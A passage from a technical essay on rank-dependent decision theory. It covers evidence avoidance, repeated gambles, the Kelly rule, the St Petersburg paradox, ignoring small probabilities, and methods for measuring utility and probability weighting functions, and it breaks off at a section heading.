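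Suppose a machine can detect whether the ticket is one of the first eleven, and will then choose a lottery according to the agent's instructions. The example agent tells it to take L1 in either case, and loses nothing. If the machine can detect the exact number, the agent tells it to take L1 on ticket 1 and L2 on the others, a plan worth 1.01. The agent would welcome any such machine, and objects only to looking at the ticket and then deciding for itself.

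This explains much of the feeling that free information can't hurt. We imagine using the information in whatever way now seems best, and the example agent would never refuse if it could do that. But its later preferences prevent this. The fault, if there is one, therefore lies in the conflict between its preferences at different times, which the money pump also exploits.

A resolute agent does not face this conflict. It looks, learns that the ticket is one of the first eleven, and keeps the $1 million as planned. If it can learn the exact number, it plans to use that information. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, call this vindication of looking "somewhat" trivial. The resolute agent can accept any evidence because it is prepared to ignore it. The agent avoids Wakker's objection but still faces Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice.

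### Evidence and accurate beliefs

The example agent avoids evidence only before a choice that the evidence might change. Once it has taken L1 and can no longer change its mind, it doesn't mind learning about the ticket. Its probabilities fit the evidence it has, and it updates correctly if it does look, so its refusal to look doesn't mean that it prefers false beliefs.

Buchak suggested that refusing evidence could be a sensible way to pursue practical goals and still be a failure of inquiry. This would explain why the refusal seems wrong even if probability weighting is rational. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that her suggestion fails because an agent that weights probabilities may refuse evidence even when its only goal is accuracy.

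Suppose an agent is 65% confident in some claim, and free evidence is equally likely to raise its confidence to 70% or lower it to 60%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is minus the squared distance between the agent's probability and the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false. The expected score is −0.2275 without the evidence and −0.2250 with it, so an agent that maximises expected accuracy will look at the evidence. Graham Oddie proved in 1997 that relevant evidence always raises expected accuracy, on any measure by which an agent expects its own probabilities to be more accurate than any others.

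Under the Brier score, an agent with r(p) = p² that is 65% confident in a claim would rate a probability of 50% above its own, because 50% limits how wrong it can be. Campbell-Moore and Salow therefore use a measure on which this agent considers its own probability best. They divide the squared distance from the truth by the agent's probability for the claim or for its negation, whichever is larger. On this measure, the agent assigns −0.455 to staying at 65% and −0.470 to looking at the evidence. It refuses to look because the evidence has a 45% chance of moving it away from the truth, and it gives that danger extra weight.

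They prove that cases like this exist for every smooth r that gives each chance less than its full weight. These cases arise when the evidence is weak enough and the agent is not already at 50%. Refusals like Wakker's require evidence strong enough to change a choice, but here the agent may refuse evidence that would barely change its opinion.

The most doubtful premise is that an agent should apply its practical attitude to risk when seeking the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow reason that r describes how an agent pursues its goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants only the truth should pursue it in the same way. This fits Buchak's account of r. She could still hold that inquirers should aim at expected accuracy whatever their attitude to risk, but then someone who cared only about accuracy might have to act against the norms of inquiry.

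The argument also requires that agents with different attitudes to risk measure accuracy differently, which is in tension with a theory that is supposed to keep attitudes to risk separate from values. Campbell-Moore and Salow acknowledge this, and describe a more permissive view that blocks part of their conclusion, on which gathering evidence is acceptable if *any* reasonable attitude to risk recommends it. Since neutrality about risk is reasonable, gathering evidence is always allowed on this view, though not always required.

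## Repeated gambles and very small probabilities

An older argument for expected utility is based on what happens when an agent takes the same gamble many times, rather than on axioms or money pumps.

### The long run and the single choice

Suppose a coin flip costs $100 on tails and pays $150 on heads, an average gain of $25. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent flips almost certainly lies close to $25. The chance of an overall loss is one half after one flip, 1.8% after a hundred and less than one in a billion after a thousand. So someone who takes the flip many times will almost certainly end up richer than if they had always refused it.

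The long-run argument has an obvious gap, because a single choice has no long run. Someone who flips the coin once either loses $100 or wins $150, and never gets the average of $25. The argument also adds up the results of separate gambles, which makes sense for money but not always for utility. If utility only summarises an agent's preferences between lotteries, the sum of the utilities from a hundred gambles doesn't measure anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that long-run arguments lost favour as fewer theorists thought of utility as a real quantity.

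The long-run argument supports a policy because it will probably do better, but in a single choice the option with the lower expected value can be the one that will probably do better. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay about saving lives, compares saving one person for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten people on average but has a 99% chance of saving nobody. The essay therefore defends the gamble without appealing to the long run.

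One of its arguments treats a small chance of saving many people as a series of coin flips. If an even chance of saving two people is as good as saving one for certain, an even chance of four is as good as two, and so on, then seven flips make a 0.8% chance of saving 128 people as good as saving one. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is clearly better than that. But an agent with r(p) = p² that values every life equally would reject the first gamble. It is still consistent, but it needs an even chance of saving four people to give up saving one for certain, so seven flips make a 0.8% chance of saving 16,384 people as good as saving one.

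Another argument treats the gamble as a draw from an urn of 100 balls, where ball 1 saves all 1,000 people and the others save no one. Changing the ball that saves Bob from ball 1 to ball 2 doesn't affect his chances, so it should make no difference. After enough such changes, every ball saves ten people. Saving ten for certain is better than saving one, so the original gamble should be better too. The example agent denies that the changes make no difference. It values the first arrangement at 0.1 lives and the last at 10, because the changes turn a 1% chance of saving anyone into a certainty of saving ten.

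For the people in danger, though, nothing has changed. If the safe option saves one of the 1,000 at random, each of them has a 0.1% chance of survival with the safe option and a 1% chance with the gamble, so all of them would want the gamble. This is a good reason for a rescuer to take it, as it was for the charity choosing between the Allais lotteries. The reason doesn't apply when people gamble with their own money, since there is nobody else whose chances they could improve.

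### Why weighting fades in a bundle

An agent that weights probabilities may refuse a gamble once but accept it a hundred times. Suppose r(p) = p², utility is linear in money, and the gamble is a fair coin flip to win 150 or lose 100. One flip is then worth −100 + 0.25 × 250 = −37.5, so the agent refuses it. As before, a lottery's value to the agent is the lottery's expected utility minus half the average gap between two independent draws, which gives the same figure, 25 − 62.5 = −37.5.

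Over n independent flips, the expected gain grows in proportion to n, but the spread grows only in proportion to √n. The last two rows of the table use the normal approximation.

| Flips judged together | Expected gain | Penalty for spread | Value | Value per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | $62.50 | −$37.50 | −$37.50 |
| 7 | $175 | $183 | −$8 | −$1.18 |
| 8 | $200 | $196 | $4 | $0.45 |
| 100 | $2,500 | $705 | $1,795 | $17.95 |
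| 1,000 | $25,000 | $2,230 | $22,770 | $22.77 |

The agent accepts any bundle of eight or more. The weighting function has less effect as the bundle grows. In a very large bundle, the chance of averaging at least $24 a flip is nearly 1, and the chance of averaging at least $26 is nearly 0. Every weighting function maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so any continuous r gives almost the same result as r(p) = p.

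This depends on the flips being independent. If a single coin decides all hundred, the bundle is one flip with stakes a hundred times larger, worth −$3,750. Many real risks are partly correlated, such as investments that all lose value in the same recession. If every pair of flips has a correlation of ρ and the total is still roughly normal, the value per flip approaches 25 − 70.5√ρ as the bundle grows. If ρ is above about 0.13, the agent refuses the bundle however large it is.

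### Samuelson's colleague

In 1963 Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague at lunch an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Many people would probably answer the same way. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than one chance in 2,000 of losing money.

Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser can't have these preferences if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach during the series. The argument works backwards:

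1. After 99 bets, whatever the results so far, the agent would rather stop than take another. So 99 bets are better than 100.
2. By the same reasoning, 98 bets are better than 99, and so on down.
3. So no bets are better than 100.

Samuelson called it a fallacy to believe that repeating a bad bet enough times can make it good. But step 1 is an inference from what the agent would prefer after each possible run of results to what it should prefer before the series begins. That is Savage's informal version of the sure-thing principle, which probability weighting violates. With linear utility, the example agent values one of the colleague's bets at −$25, so it refuses a single bet at any level of wealth. Yet it accepts three or more together and values a hundred at about $4,155.

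Expected utility maximisers can share the colleague's preferences if they would refuse the single bet only at some levels of wealth. But if the colleague would refuse it at any level, as seems sensible enough, expected utility can't represent him. (Caution of that kind over small bets also runs into Rabin's theorem.)

### A lifetime of small risks

Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, bases an objection to probability weighting on the case of Samuelson's colleague, which seems to support it. Nobody faces just one risky choice. A commuter can cycle, which always takes the same time, or take a train that may be early or late. At lunch she can have something reliably bland or try a restaurant where the food is sometimes great and sometimes unpleasant. She will make such choices thousands of times.

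If she is resolute, she plans the whole series at once, and each small risk is worth about its expected utility, for the same reason as in the bundle of flips. So she should take almost every small gamble with a positive expectation, including the one Samuelson's colleague refused. For resolute agents who look ahead, Buchak's theory therefore recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility, even though it was meant to justify ordinary caution about small risks.

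The agent could avoid this by considering fewer choices at a time, but then the theory's advice depends on how she groups them, even when the options themselves stay the same. Suppose that the train and the risky restaurant each have the same utilities as the colleague's bet. If the commuter plans two journeys together, she should cycle both times, but if she plans three, she should take the train every time. If she plans two journeys and a lunch, she should take the train both times and eat at the risky restaurant.

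With sophisticated choice, she can keep refusing. She expects to refuse tomorrow's gamble, so she evaluates today's on its own and refuses it too. Over the years she gives up an almost certain gain, and she would pay a good deal at the start to bind herself to accept. Thoma adds that even a sophisticated agent may accept if there is no known last gamble, because she then has no final choice from which to reason backwards. That seems right, but constant refusal is also consistent, since an agent who expects to refuse from tomorrow onwards has good reason to refuse today.

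Defenders of probability weighting could say that rationality permits any grouping and either way of choosing over time. Thoma replies that a given weighting function r would then fit almost any behaviour. An extremely cautious agent might accept every small gamble because it takes a long view, and a bolder one might refuse them because it takes a short one. The function would give little guidance and would no longer describe a stable trait such as prudence.

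The problem arises even before the agent makes any plans. Suppose that, because of other events, its lifetime wealth is already normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10,000. Adding one independent flip for −$100 or +$150 hardly changes the overall spread. The example agent, with linear utility, now values that flip at about $24.56 instead of −$37.50. The agent need not be resolute or expect further flips for this to happen, as long as it counts the risks it already faces.

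For large risks, however, the other uncertainty makes little difference. The same agent values a coin flip to lose $1 million or win $1.5 million at about −$375,000, whether or not it counts that uncertainty. Probability weighting therefore still matters for stakes that are large compared with everything else in the agent's life, and for correlated risks. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, also concludes that long-run arguments don't justify rejecting theories that allow risk aversion.

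Armendt compares a gamble over plus or minus 10 units of utility, something like an unexpected $100, with one over plus or minus a billion, where losing means something like slow death by torture. Buchak's theory applies the same r to both, and Armendt asks why it would be irrational to be more cautious about the second. Once the agent counts its other risks, a single r already makes it nearly neutral about the small gamble and very cautious about the large one. But on this answer, r no longer explains why people refuse small bets.

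### When a million dollars is a gamble

Thoma and Weisberg's objection that even a guaranteed $1 million leaves the agent's future uncertain rests on the same effect. The earlier example spread the agent's luck evenly over a range, but Thoma and Weisberg model each outcome as a bell curve. The curves for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are centred on utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and all have the same standard deviation σ.

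With σ = 0.2 and r(p) = p², L1 is worth 0.887 and L2 is worth 0.900, while L3 is worth −0.079 and L4 −0.073, so the agent again chooses L2 and L4. L2's expected utility is 0.09 higher than L1's. When the prizes are certain, L2 also has a penalty for spread of 0.10, which slightly outweighs this advantage, so the agent chooses L1. When the prizes are uncertain, L1 has a penalty too, and L2's is only 0.08 larger, so the agent chooses L2.

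A weighting function of the form r(p) = pˣ restores the Allais choices at σ = 0.1 if x is between about 2.05 and 2.9. This range shrinks as σ rises, and no exponent works at σ = 0.2 or above. But Thoma and Weisberg consider a σ as small as 0.1 implausible, because the difference between nothing and $1 million would then be ten standard deviations. It would be almost impossible for life to turn out worse with the money than one would have expected without it.

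Buchak first disputes the numbers, because she thinks that most people value $5 million less than twice as much as $1 million. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, the ratio of the two values is below 2 for anyone with less than about $340,000. With a ratio of 1.3, r(p) = p² produces the Allais choices at σ = 0.1. But under logarithmic utility, a ratio of 1.3 implies total wealth of only about $5,000, and σ still has to be small.

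So she also changes the shape of the curves. Being rich makes the worst lives much less likely but leaves a long tail of possible misfortunes. Life without the prize will probably be fine but not great, with a long tail of better possibilities. If the curves are strongly skewed in these directions, the Allais choices return at spreads of up to 0.17, again with r(p) = p² and a ratio of 1.3. In this model, life with $1 million has a 0.3% chance of falling below the midpoint between the two prizes, and life without it has the same chance of rising above the midpoint. These chances are more believable than those in the model with σ = 0.1. Buchak concedes that all such models are speculative, because nobody knows how Allais choosers picture the money.

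Buchak's other reply is that a thought experiment defines its own outcomes. Someone who answers a trolley problem by jumping onto the tracks has not accepted the set-up, and neither has someone who worries about what may go wrong after winning $1 million. People who explain their Allais choices talk about taking no risk, so they apparently treat the million as a sure thing. Buchak also points to experiments whose outcomes are closer to being valuable in themselves. In a small 2003 study of health outcomes by Adam Oliver, 14 of 38 subjects made choices equivalent to the Allais choices.

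She adds that if people ought to treat the million as a gamble, they have misapplied a good reason, and her theory still explains why that reason is good where it applies. This fairly defends the theory as an account of what a guarantee is worth, but it also makes the theory less useful as a guide to life, where such guarantees are rare.

### Growth and the Kelly rule

In all the bundles so far, the gains and losses from each bet are added together. Wealth often compounds instead, because an investor bets with the money left after earlier bets. Suppose a gambler stakes a fixed share of their wealth on each coin flip, at the same odds as the $100/$150 flip. They lose the stake on tails and win one and a half times the stake on heads.

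| Share staked on each flip | Average wealth after 100 flips | Median wealth after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 59 times the start | 7.7 times the start |
| One third | 2,994 times | No change |
| One half | About 130,000 times | 0.1% of the start |
| Everything | About 4.9 billion times | Nothing |

Higher stakes raise the average outcome, but only because of a few extraordinarily lucky runs. A gambler who stakes everything on each bet is almost certain to lose it all.

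If Xᵢ is the factor by which flip i multiplies wealth, then wealth after n flips is W₀X₁X₂…Xₙ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the growth rate per flip is

(1/n) × log(Wₙ/W₀) = (log X₁ + … + log Xₙ)/n.

By the law of large numbers, this approaches the expected value of log X. Maximising long-run growth therefore means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. This is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. For this bet, the rule gives a stake of one sixth of wealth.

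The effect of probability weighting doesn't fade when wealth compounds, because the spread of final wealth grows faster than its average. Suppose the example agent, with linear utility, must choose one share of its wealth to stake in every round of a very long series. It values each share at the expected final wealth from the worse of two independent runs, so a lucky run counts only if both are lucky. Over a long series, it therefore ranks the shares by the expected square root of X and stakes one third, whereas an expected utility maximiser with linear utility would stake everything.

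Ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, holds that an agent should maximise its long-run growth rate. The utility function that represents the agent's choices then depends on how wealth evolves, and is logarithmic if gains compound and linear if they add up. The 2026 forum essay that compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate claims that such an agent violates independence, because its utility function changes with its surroundings.

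A commenter on the essay objected that the agent's goal need not change, because the agent can always maximise the expected logarithm of its final wealth. A change in how wealth evolves alters which lotteries over final wealth the agent's actions lead to, but not how it ranks those lotteries. The same goal also explains the nearly linear behaviour, since the logarithm is almost a straight line for gains and losses that are small compared with total wealth.

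The objection is correct for this kind of agent, which satisfies independence because expected log wealth is an expected utility. The essay's claim could still be true in another sense. An agent might rank the same lottery over final wealth differently depending on the process behind it, so it would not be choosing between lotteries by their prizes and probabilities alone. But even this agent would satisfy independence within each process, so it would behave nothing like the example agent.

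The Allais lotteries confirm this. Someone who maximises expected log wealth takes L2 and L4 unless their total wealth is below about ten cents. The growth rule therefore doesn't support the Allais choices, which the essay also defends. It also has the same gap as all long-run arguments. Long-run growth gives a gambler who will flip only once no reason to use logarithmic utility, though the gambler may have other good reasons to use it.

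### The St Petersburg game

Repetition makes extreme results rare, but a single lottery can be built so that they dominate its expected value. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the best-known example in a letter of 1713. A player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if this takes n flips. Each possible number of flips adds (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected payoff. The total is therefore infinite, but hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play.

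Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility makes the value finite. (Someone who started with no money would value the game at $4.) Squaring the probabilities also works, even if utility is linear in the payoff. The player gets at least $2 for certain. The chance of getting at least 4 is 1/2, of getting at least 8 is 1/4, and so on, so the example agent values the game at

2 + (1/2)² × 2 + (1/4)² × 4 + (1/8)² × 8 + … = 2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 3.

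It can also compare the game with the Petrograd game, which pays one dollar more in every case and to which it assigns a value of 4. Ordinary expected utility gives both games the same infinite value, although the Petrograd game is plainly better.

But larger payoffs bring the problem back. If the game pays 4ⁿ, the agent's sum is

4 + (1/4) × 12 + (1/16) × 48 + … = 4 + 3 + 3 + …,

which is infinite. For any r that gives every positive chance some weight, there are payoffs that grow fast enough to do this, unless utility has an upper limit. The same is true of logarithmic utility, so neither remedy is general.

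Functions that overweight small chances can give infinite value to a gamble with a finite expected payoff. A game that pays 1.5ⁿ dollars if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n has an expected payoff of $3. With linear utility and Prelec's inverse-S function, its value is infinite, because the weights shrink more slowly than the payoffs grow.

Squaring doesn't help with losses either. The example agent values a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million at a ten-thousandth of a cent, but it would pay about $2 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million. In the Pasadena game, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n dollars if n is even. The game's expected payoff is undefined because the sum depends on the order of its terms. The example agent, however, values the game at minus infinity, and it gives the same value to the Altadena game, which pays a dollar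 more in every case.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Some theorists would ignore chances that are small enough. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists d'Alembert, Buffon and Borel among those who followed him. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of the idea since 2014. If the cut-off is one in a million, only the first 19 prizes in the St Petersburg game count, and the game is worth $19. If the nth prize is $4ⁿ instead, the game is worth about $1 million, and its value stays finite however large the prizes are.

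The simplest version of the rule depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If outcomes are distinguished by the serial numbers on the banknotes, a 10% chance of $1,000 becomes a million outcomes, each with a probability below the cut-off. Applying the cut-off to the chance of getting *at least* a given amount avoids this problem. The result is a rank-dependent theory in which r(p) = 0 for all sufficiently small p. But then the agent is indifferent between nothing and a free ticket with a one-in-two-million chance of a fortune, which violates stochastic dominance.

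Bundling also matters for an agent that ignores very small probabilities. If it ignores a one-in-a-million risk of death, it may take that risk every time it comes up. After a million such occasions, it has a 63% chance of being dead. It would never accept a 63% risk if it considered all the occasions together. The agent could apply its probability cut-off to its whole life, but it would then have to consider most of the risks it hoped to ignore.

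Petra Kosonen objects that ignoring small probabilities violates independence and exposes an agent to money pumps. Suppose that the cut-off is 1% and that an agent has a 25% chance of getting to choose between $1,000 and a 2% chance of $1 million. If it gets the choice, it will take the 2% chance, which has an expected payoff of $20,000. Beforehand, however, planning to do so gives it only a 0.5% chance of $1 million, which it ignores. It therefore prefers the plan of taking the $1,000, and would pay almost $250 now to prevent itself from choosing the 2% chance later. As with the earlier pumps, a resolute agent can avoid this payment by sticking to its plan.

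Beckstead and Thomas raise a more general difficulty in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, arguing that every view must accept one of three unattractive consequences. An agent might start with a good prize for certain and repeatedly be offered a trade that makes the prize ten times better but multiplies the chance of getting it by 0.999. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 20,000 of them the agent has swapped a certain prize for a two-in-a-billion chance of an enormous one.

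An agent that accepts every exchange and the final result is called reckless. An agent that refuses any one of the exchanges is called timid, because it turns down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny drop in its chance of winning. The remaining possibility is to like each exchange but not the final result, which violates transitivity.

The example agent with linear utility is reckless. Each exchange multiplies the value of what it holds by almost ten, because 0.999 squared is still about 0.998. More generally, if utility is unbounded and every positive probability gets some weight, weighting changes how large the prize has to be but can't prevent recklessness.

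An agent that ignores small probabilities is timid. If its chance of a prize is just above the cut-off, it won't accept a chance just below, however much better the prize becomes. An agent whose utility has an upper limit is also timid, since beyond some point a prize ten times larger is hardly any better. But unlike the first agent, it gives some value to every positive chance of something better, and it satisfies the independence axiom. *On expected utility, part 2* cites the threat of fanaticism, its name for this kind of recklessness, as a reason to be interested in upper limits on utility.

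*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that people who want to do as much good as possible can face such cases when they choose a career or a charity. It also mentions Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for the victim's wallet. If the victim thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger is honest, squaring that chance makes the promise a trillion times less attractive, but the stranger can promise a trillion times more. Threatening a terrible loss would work even better, because the example agent gives a tiny chance of the worst outcome a weight of about twice its probability.

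## Measuring utility when probabilities are weighted

Every example so far has taken the agent's utilities as given, but in practice an observer sees only choices and has to infer the utilities from them. Decision analysts, for example, ask a client about a few simple gambles, estimate the client's utilities from the answers, and use them to recommend a choice in a harder problem, often a medical one. They usually assume that the client maximises expected utility. If the client weights probabilities instead, the inferred utilities will be wrong.

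### The standard gamble

The best-known method of measuring utility, the standard gamble, is based on a step in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. It uses a best outcome, a worst outcome and one in between. In medicine, the best outcome is often full health and the worst is death. The analyst varies p until the client is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for sure and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best and worst outcomes have utilities 1 and 0, the lottery's expected utility is p, so the analyst records p as the utility of the middle outcome.

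The example agent is indifferent between $1 million for sure and a chance p of $5 million when p² × 2 = 1, or p ≈ 0.707. The analyst concludes that $1 million has 71% of the utility of $5 million, but it has only half.

In a standard gamble, a rank-dependent agent's answer is the probability p at which r(p) equals the middle outcome's utility, so p equals that utility only if r(p) = p. If r is convex, the method overstates the utility of every middle outcome. If r is inverse-S-shaped, it understates low utilities and overstates high ones. With Prelec's function at γ = 0.65, for example, an outcome with a utility of 0.1 is assigned 0.03, and an outcome with a utility of 0.9 is assigned 0.97.

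Probability weighting also distorts the certainty-equivalent method, which fixes the lottery and varies the sure amount. An agent with r(p) = p² that values every dollar equally is indifferent between $25 and an even chance of $100. An analyst who assumes expected utility would then wrongly conclude that $25 has half the utility of $100. In practice, the two methods also tend to give different utilities. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, cite an experiment in which the measured utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on the procedure.

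### What simple lotteries hide

The analyst would not discover the mistake about the example agent by asking more questions of the same kind. With the utility of nothing set at 0, the example agent values any lottery of the form "a chance p of x, otherwise nothing" at p²u(x). An expected utility maximiser whose utility function is √u values the same lottery at p√u(x), which is the square root of p²u(x). Taking square roots of non-negative numbers preserves their order, so the two agents make identical choices among all these lotteries.

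The trick works for any power. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, write the value of a simple lottery as a weight for its probability times a value for its prize. Raising both factors to the same power leaves every choice as it was. So the agent's indifference between $1 million and a 70.7% chance of $5 million fits any of these descriptions, and so does everything else it does with simple lotteries:

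| Assumed weighting function | Utility of $5M, if $1M has utility 1 |
|---|---|
| r(p) = √p | 1.19 |
| r(p) = p (expected utility) | 1.41 |
| r(p) = p² | 2 |
| r(p) = p³ | 2.83 |

An agent with an inverse-S function is easier to detect, because no power of p has that shape. Tversky and Wakker report that the median subject in one experiment found a 5% chance of $100 as good as $14 and a 95% chance as good as $78. If that subject maximized expected utility, the first $14 would provide 5% of the utility of $100, the next $64 would provide 90%, and the last $22 would provide 5%. Such a curve is hard to believe, and no single utility curve for money can produce the same pattern over the wide range of payoffs where it appears. But simple lotteries still don't determine the power. Someone who fits a curve to them has to assume a shape for utility, and the amount of weighting they find depends on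 that assumption. *Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020) shows that the assumption can qualitatively change the apparent extent of rank dependence, and concludes that two-outcome lotteries are problematic evidence for or against it.

The Allais lotteries do separate the example agent from its double. The square-root agent has utilities of 0, 1 and 1.41, so it values L2 at 1.03 and prefers it to L1, which the example agent chooses. (Both agents choose L4 over L3, since those are simple lotteries.)

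Tversky and Wakker describe a more general test that works whatever the agent's utilities are. It starts with two simple lotteries that the agent considers equally good, such as a 50% chance of $1 million and a 35.4% chance of $5 million for the example agent. The test then replaces a 50% chance of nothing with a 50% chance of $1 million in each. The first lottery becomes $1 million for sure, and the second becomes a 35.4% chance of $5 million and a 50% chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise. An expected utility maximiser that was indifferent before is still indifferent, because the change adds the same expected utility to both lotteries. The example agent now values the sure $1 million at 1 and the other lottery at only 0.85, because the added chance counts for more when it makes the prize certain.

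### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, found a way to measure the utilities of an agent that weights probabilities, without knowing the weights. Their trade-off method keeps the same probability throughout and compares one change in a prize with another.

The experimenter chooses two large prizes, y and Y, where Y is better, and a probability p of getting the large prize. The procedure starts from a small outcome x₀.

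1. Find the outcome x₁ that makes the agent indifferent between {Y, p; x₀, 1 − p} and {y, p; x₁, 1 − p}. In rank-dependent utility this means

 r(p)u(Y) + [1 − r(p)]u(x₀) = r(p)u(y) + [1 − r(p)]u(x₁), and so [1 − r(p)][u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = r(p)[u(Y) − u(y)].

2. Now put x₁ in the place of x₀, and find the x₂ that makes the agent indifferent between {Y, p; x₁, 1 − p} and {y, p; x₂, 1 − p}. By the same algebra,

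 [1 − r(p)][u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = r(p)[u(Y) − u(y)].

3. The right-hand sides are the same, and 1 − r(p) multiplies both left-hand sides. So u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀), whatever r(p) is.

Repeating step 2 produces a sequence x₀, x₁, …, xₖ whose members are equally spaced in utility. If x₀ has utility 0 and xₖ has utility 1, then xⱼ has utility j/k.

To try this on the example agent, we need utilities for more amounts of money. Let the utility of x million dollars be log₄(1 + 3x), which keeps the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million at 0, 1 and 2. Take p = 0.8, with large prizes of $6 million and about $13.5 million. The agent is indifferent between an 80% chance of $13.5 million with nothing otherwise and an 80% chance of $6 million with $1 million otherwise, since both are worth 1.72. It is also indifferent between an 80% chance of $13.5 million with $1 million otherwise and an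 80% chance of $6 million with $5 million otherwise, since both are worth 2.08. Together, these indifferences imply that the utility of $1 million is exactly halfway between the utilities of nothing and $5 million, whereas the standard gamble put it 71% of the way up.

The prizes' ranks have to stay the same, as well as their probabilities. Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² values every dollar equally, a fair coin decides between the two prizes, and the large prizes are $10 apart. As long as the sequence stays below the large prizes, each step is $3.33, because the worse outcome has three times the weight of the better one. If the sequence climbs above them, the weights swap and each step becomes $30. An analyst who overlooked this would wrongly conclude that extra dollars had become worth much less to the agent. The large prizes therefore have to lie outside the range being measured.

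The agent doesn't even have to know p. Wakker and Deneffe point out that the lotteries could depend on whether an operation succeeds, or on something described only as "probable", provided the agent gives it the same weight in every question. They tested this on 54 students and medical residents, who imagined having one of two diseases and chose between operations without being told which disease it was or the exact probability of either. The outcomes were years of life. The 41 subjects with usable answers produced an average sequence of 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The widening steps mean that an extra year is worth less to someone who already expects many.

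Twenty of these subjects then answered standard gamble questions about the three middle values of their own sequences. In a second experiment, 35 people did the same for investment returns. The table compares their average answers with the predictions of two weighting functions.

| | First middle value | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility by the trade-off method | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Standard gamble, years of life | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
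| Standard gamble, money | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Prediction for r(p) = p² | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Prediction for Prelec's function, γ = 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

If the subjects had maximised expected utility, all their answers would have matched the first row. The answers about life are very close to the example agent's. But most experiments find an inverse-S weighting function, which should push the first answer below 0.25, so weighting is probably not the whole explanation. Wakker and Deneffe suspect that people who have to name a probability pay too much attention to probabilities. Loss aversion could also raise the answers, since someone who already thinks of the sure outcome as theirs will see the gamble's bad result as a loss.

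Wakker and Deneffe measured utility with the trade-off method and found that it curved about equally for money and for years of life, although the subjects were more cautious about life. They therefore attribute the extra caution to departures from expected utility. An analyst who used only standard gambles would have attributed it to how the subjects valued the years themselves.

### Measuring the weighting function

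Once the utilities are known, the standard gamble becomes useful again. Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, first builds a trade-off sequence and then looks for the probability q at which the agent is indifferent between xⱼ for sure and {xₖ, q; x₀, 1 − q}. Since xⱼ has utility j/k, and the lottery is worth r(q), it follows that

r(q) = j/k.

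For the example agent, with the sequence nothing, $1 million and $5 million, q is 0.707, so r(0.707) = 1/2. The same answer that earlier led to a false utility now gives a correct point on the weighting function. A longer sequence gives more points. If it continues to $21 million and $85 million, which have utilities of 3 and 4, the agent's answers for the three middle amounts are 0.5, 0.707 and 0.866, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. These points lie on the curve r(p) = p², and the analyst found them without assuming a formula for r.

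The two stages ask for different kinds of answer, an outcome in the first and a probability in the second, and people may respond to these differently. Abdellaoui tried to avoid the problem by inferring each indifference from a series of choices. Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000), in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis*, asked for outcomes in both stages. In one version of their second stage, the subject names the outcome z that makes {xᵢ, q; xⱼ, 1 − q} as good as {xₖ, q; z, 1 − q}, where xₖ is better than xᵢ and xᵢ is at least as good as xⱼ. The subject gives up u(xⱼ) − u(z) on one side to gain u(xₖ) − u(xᵢ) on the other, so

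r(q) = [u(xⱼ) − u(z)] / ([u(xⱼ) − u(z)] + [u(xₖ) − u(xᵢ)]).

The drawback is that z may fall between two members of the sequence, in which case its utility has to be interpolated. Bleichrodt and Pinto interviewed 51 economics students twice, two weeks apart, about hypothetical years of life. The most common weighting function had an inverse-S shape.

Both procedures build each question from earlier answers, so a subject who overstates x₁ shifts every later member of the sequence, and the error passes into r. Bleichrodt and Pinto simulated such errors and found that they had little effect in their design. Wakker and Deneffe suggest a cross-check in which the analyst replaces y with another large prize and finds the new Y that again makes x₁ the answer to the first question. With this new pair, x₂ should be the answer to the second question, x₃ to the third, and so on. As long as the ranks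 stay the same, a rank-dependent agent that makes no errors will pass this check.

### Correcting utilities before giving advice

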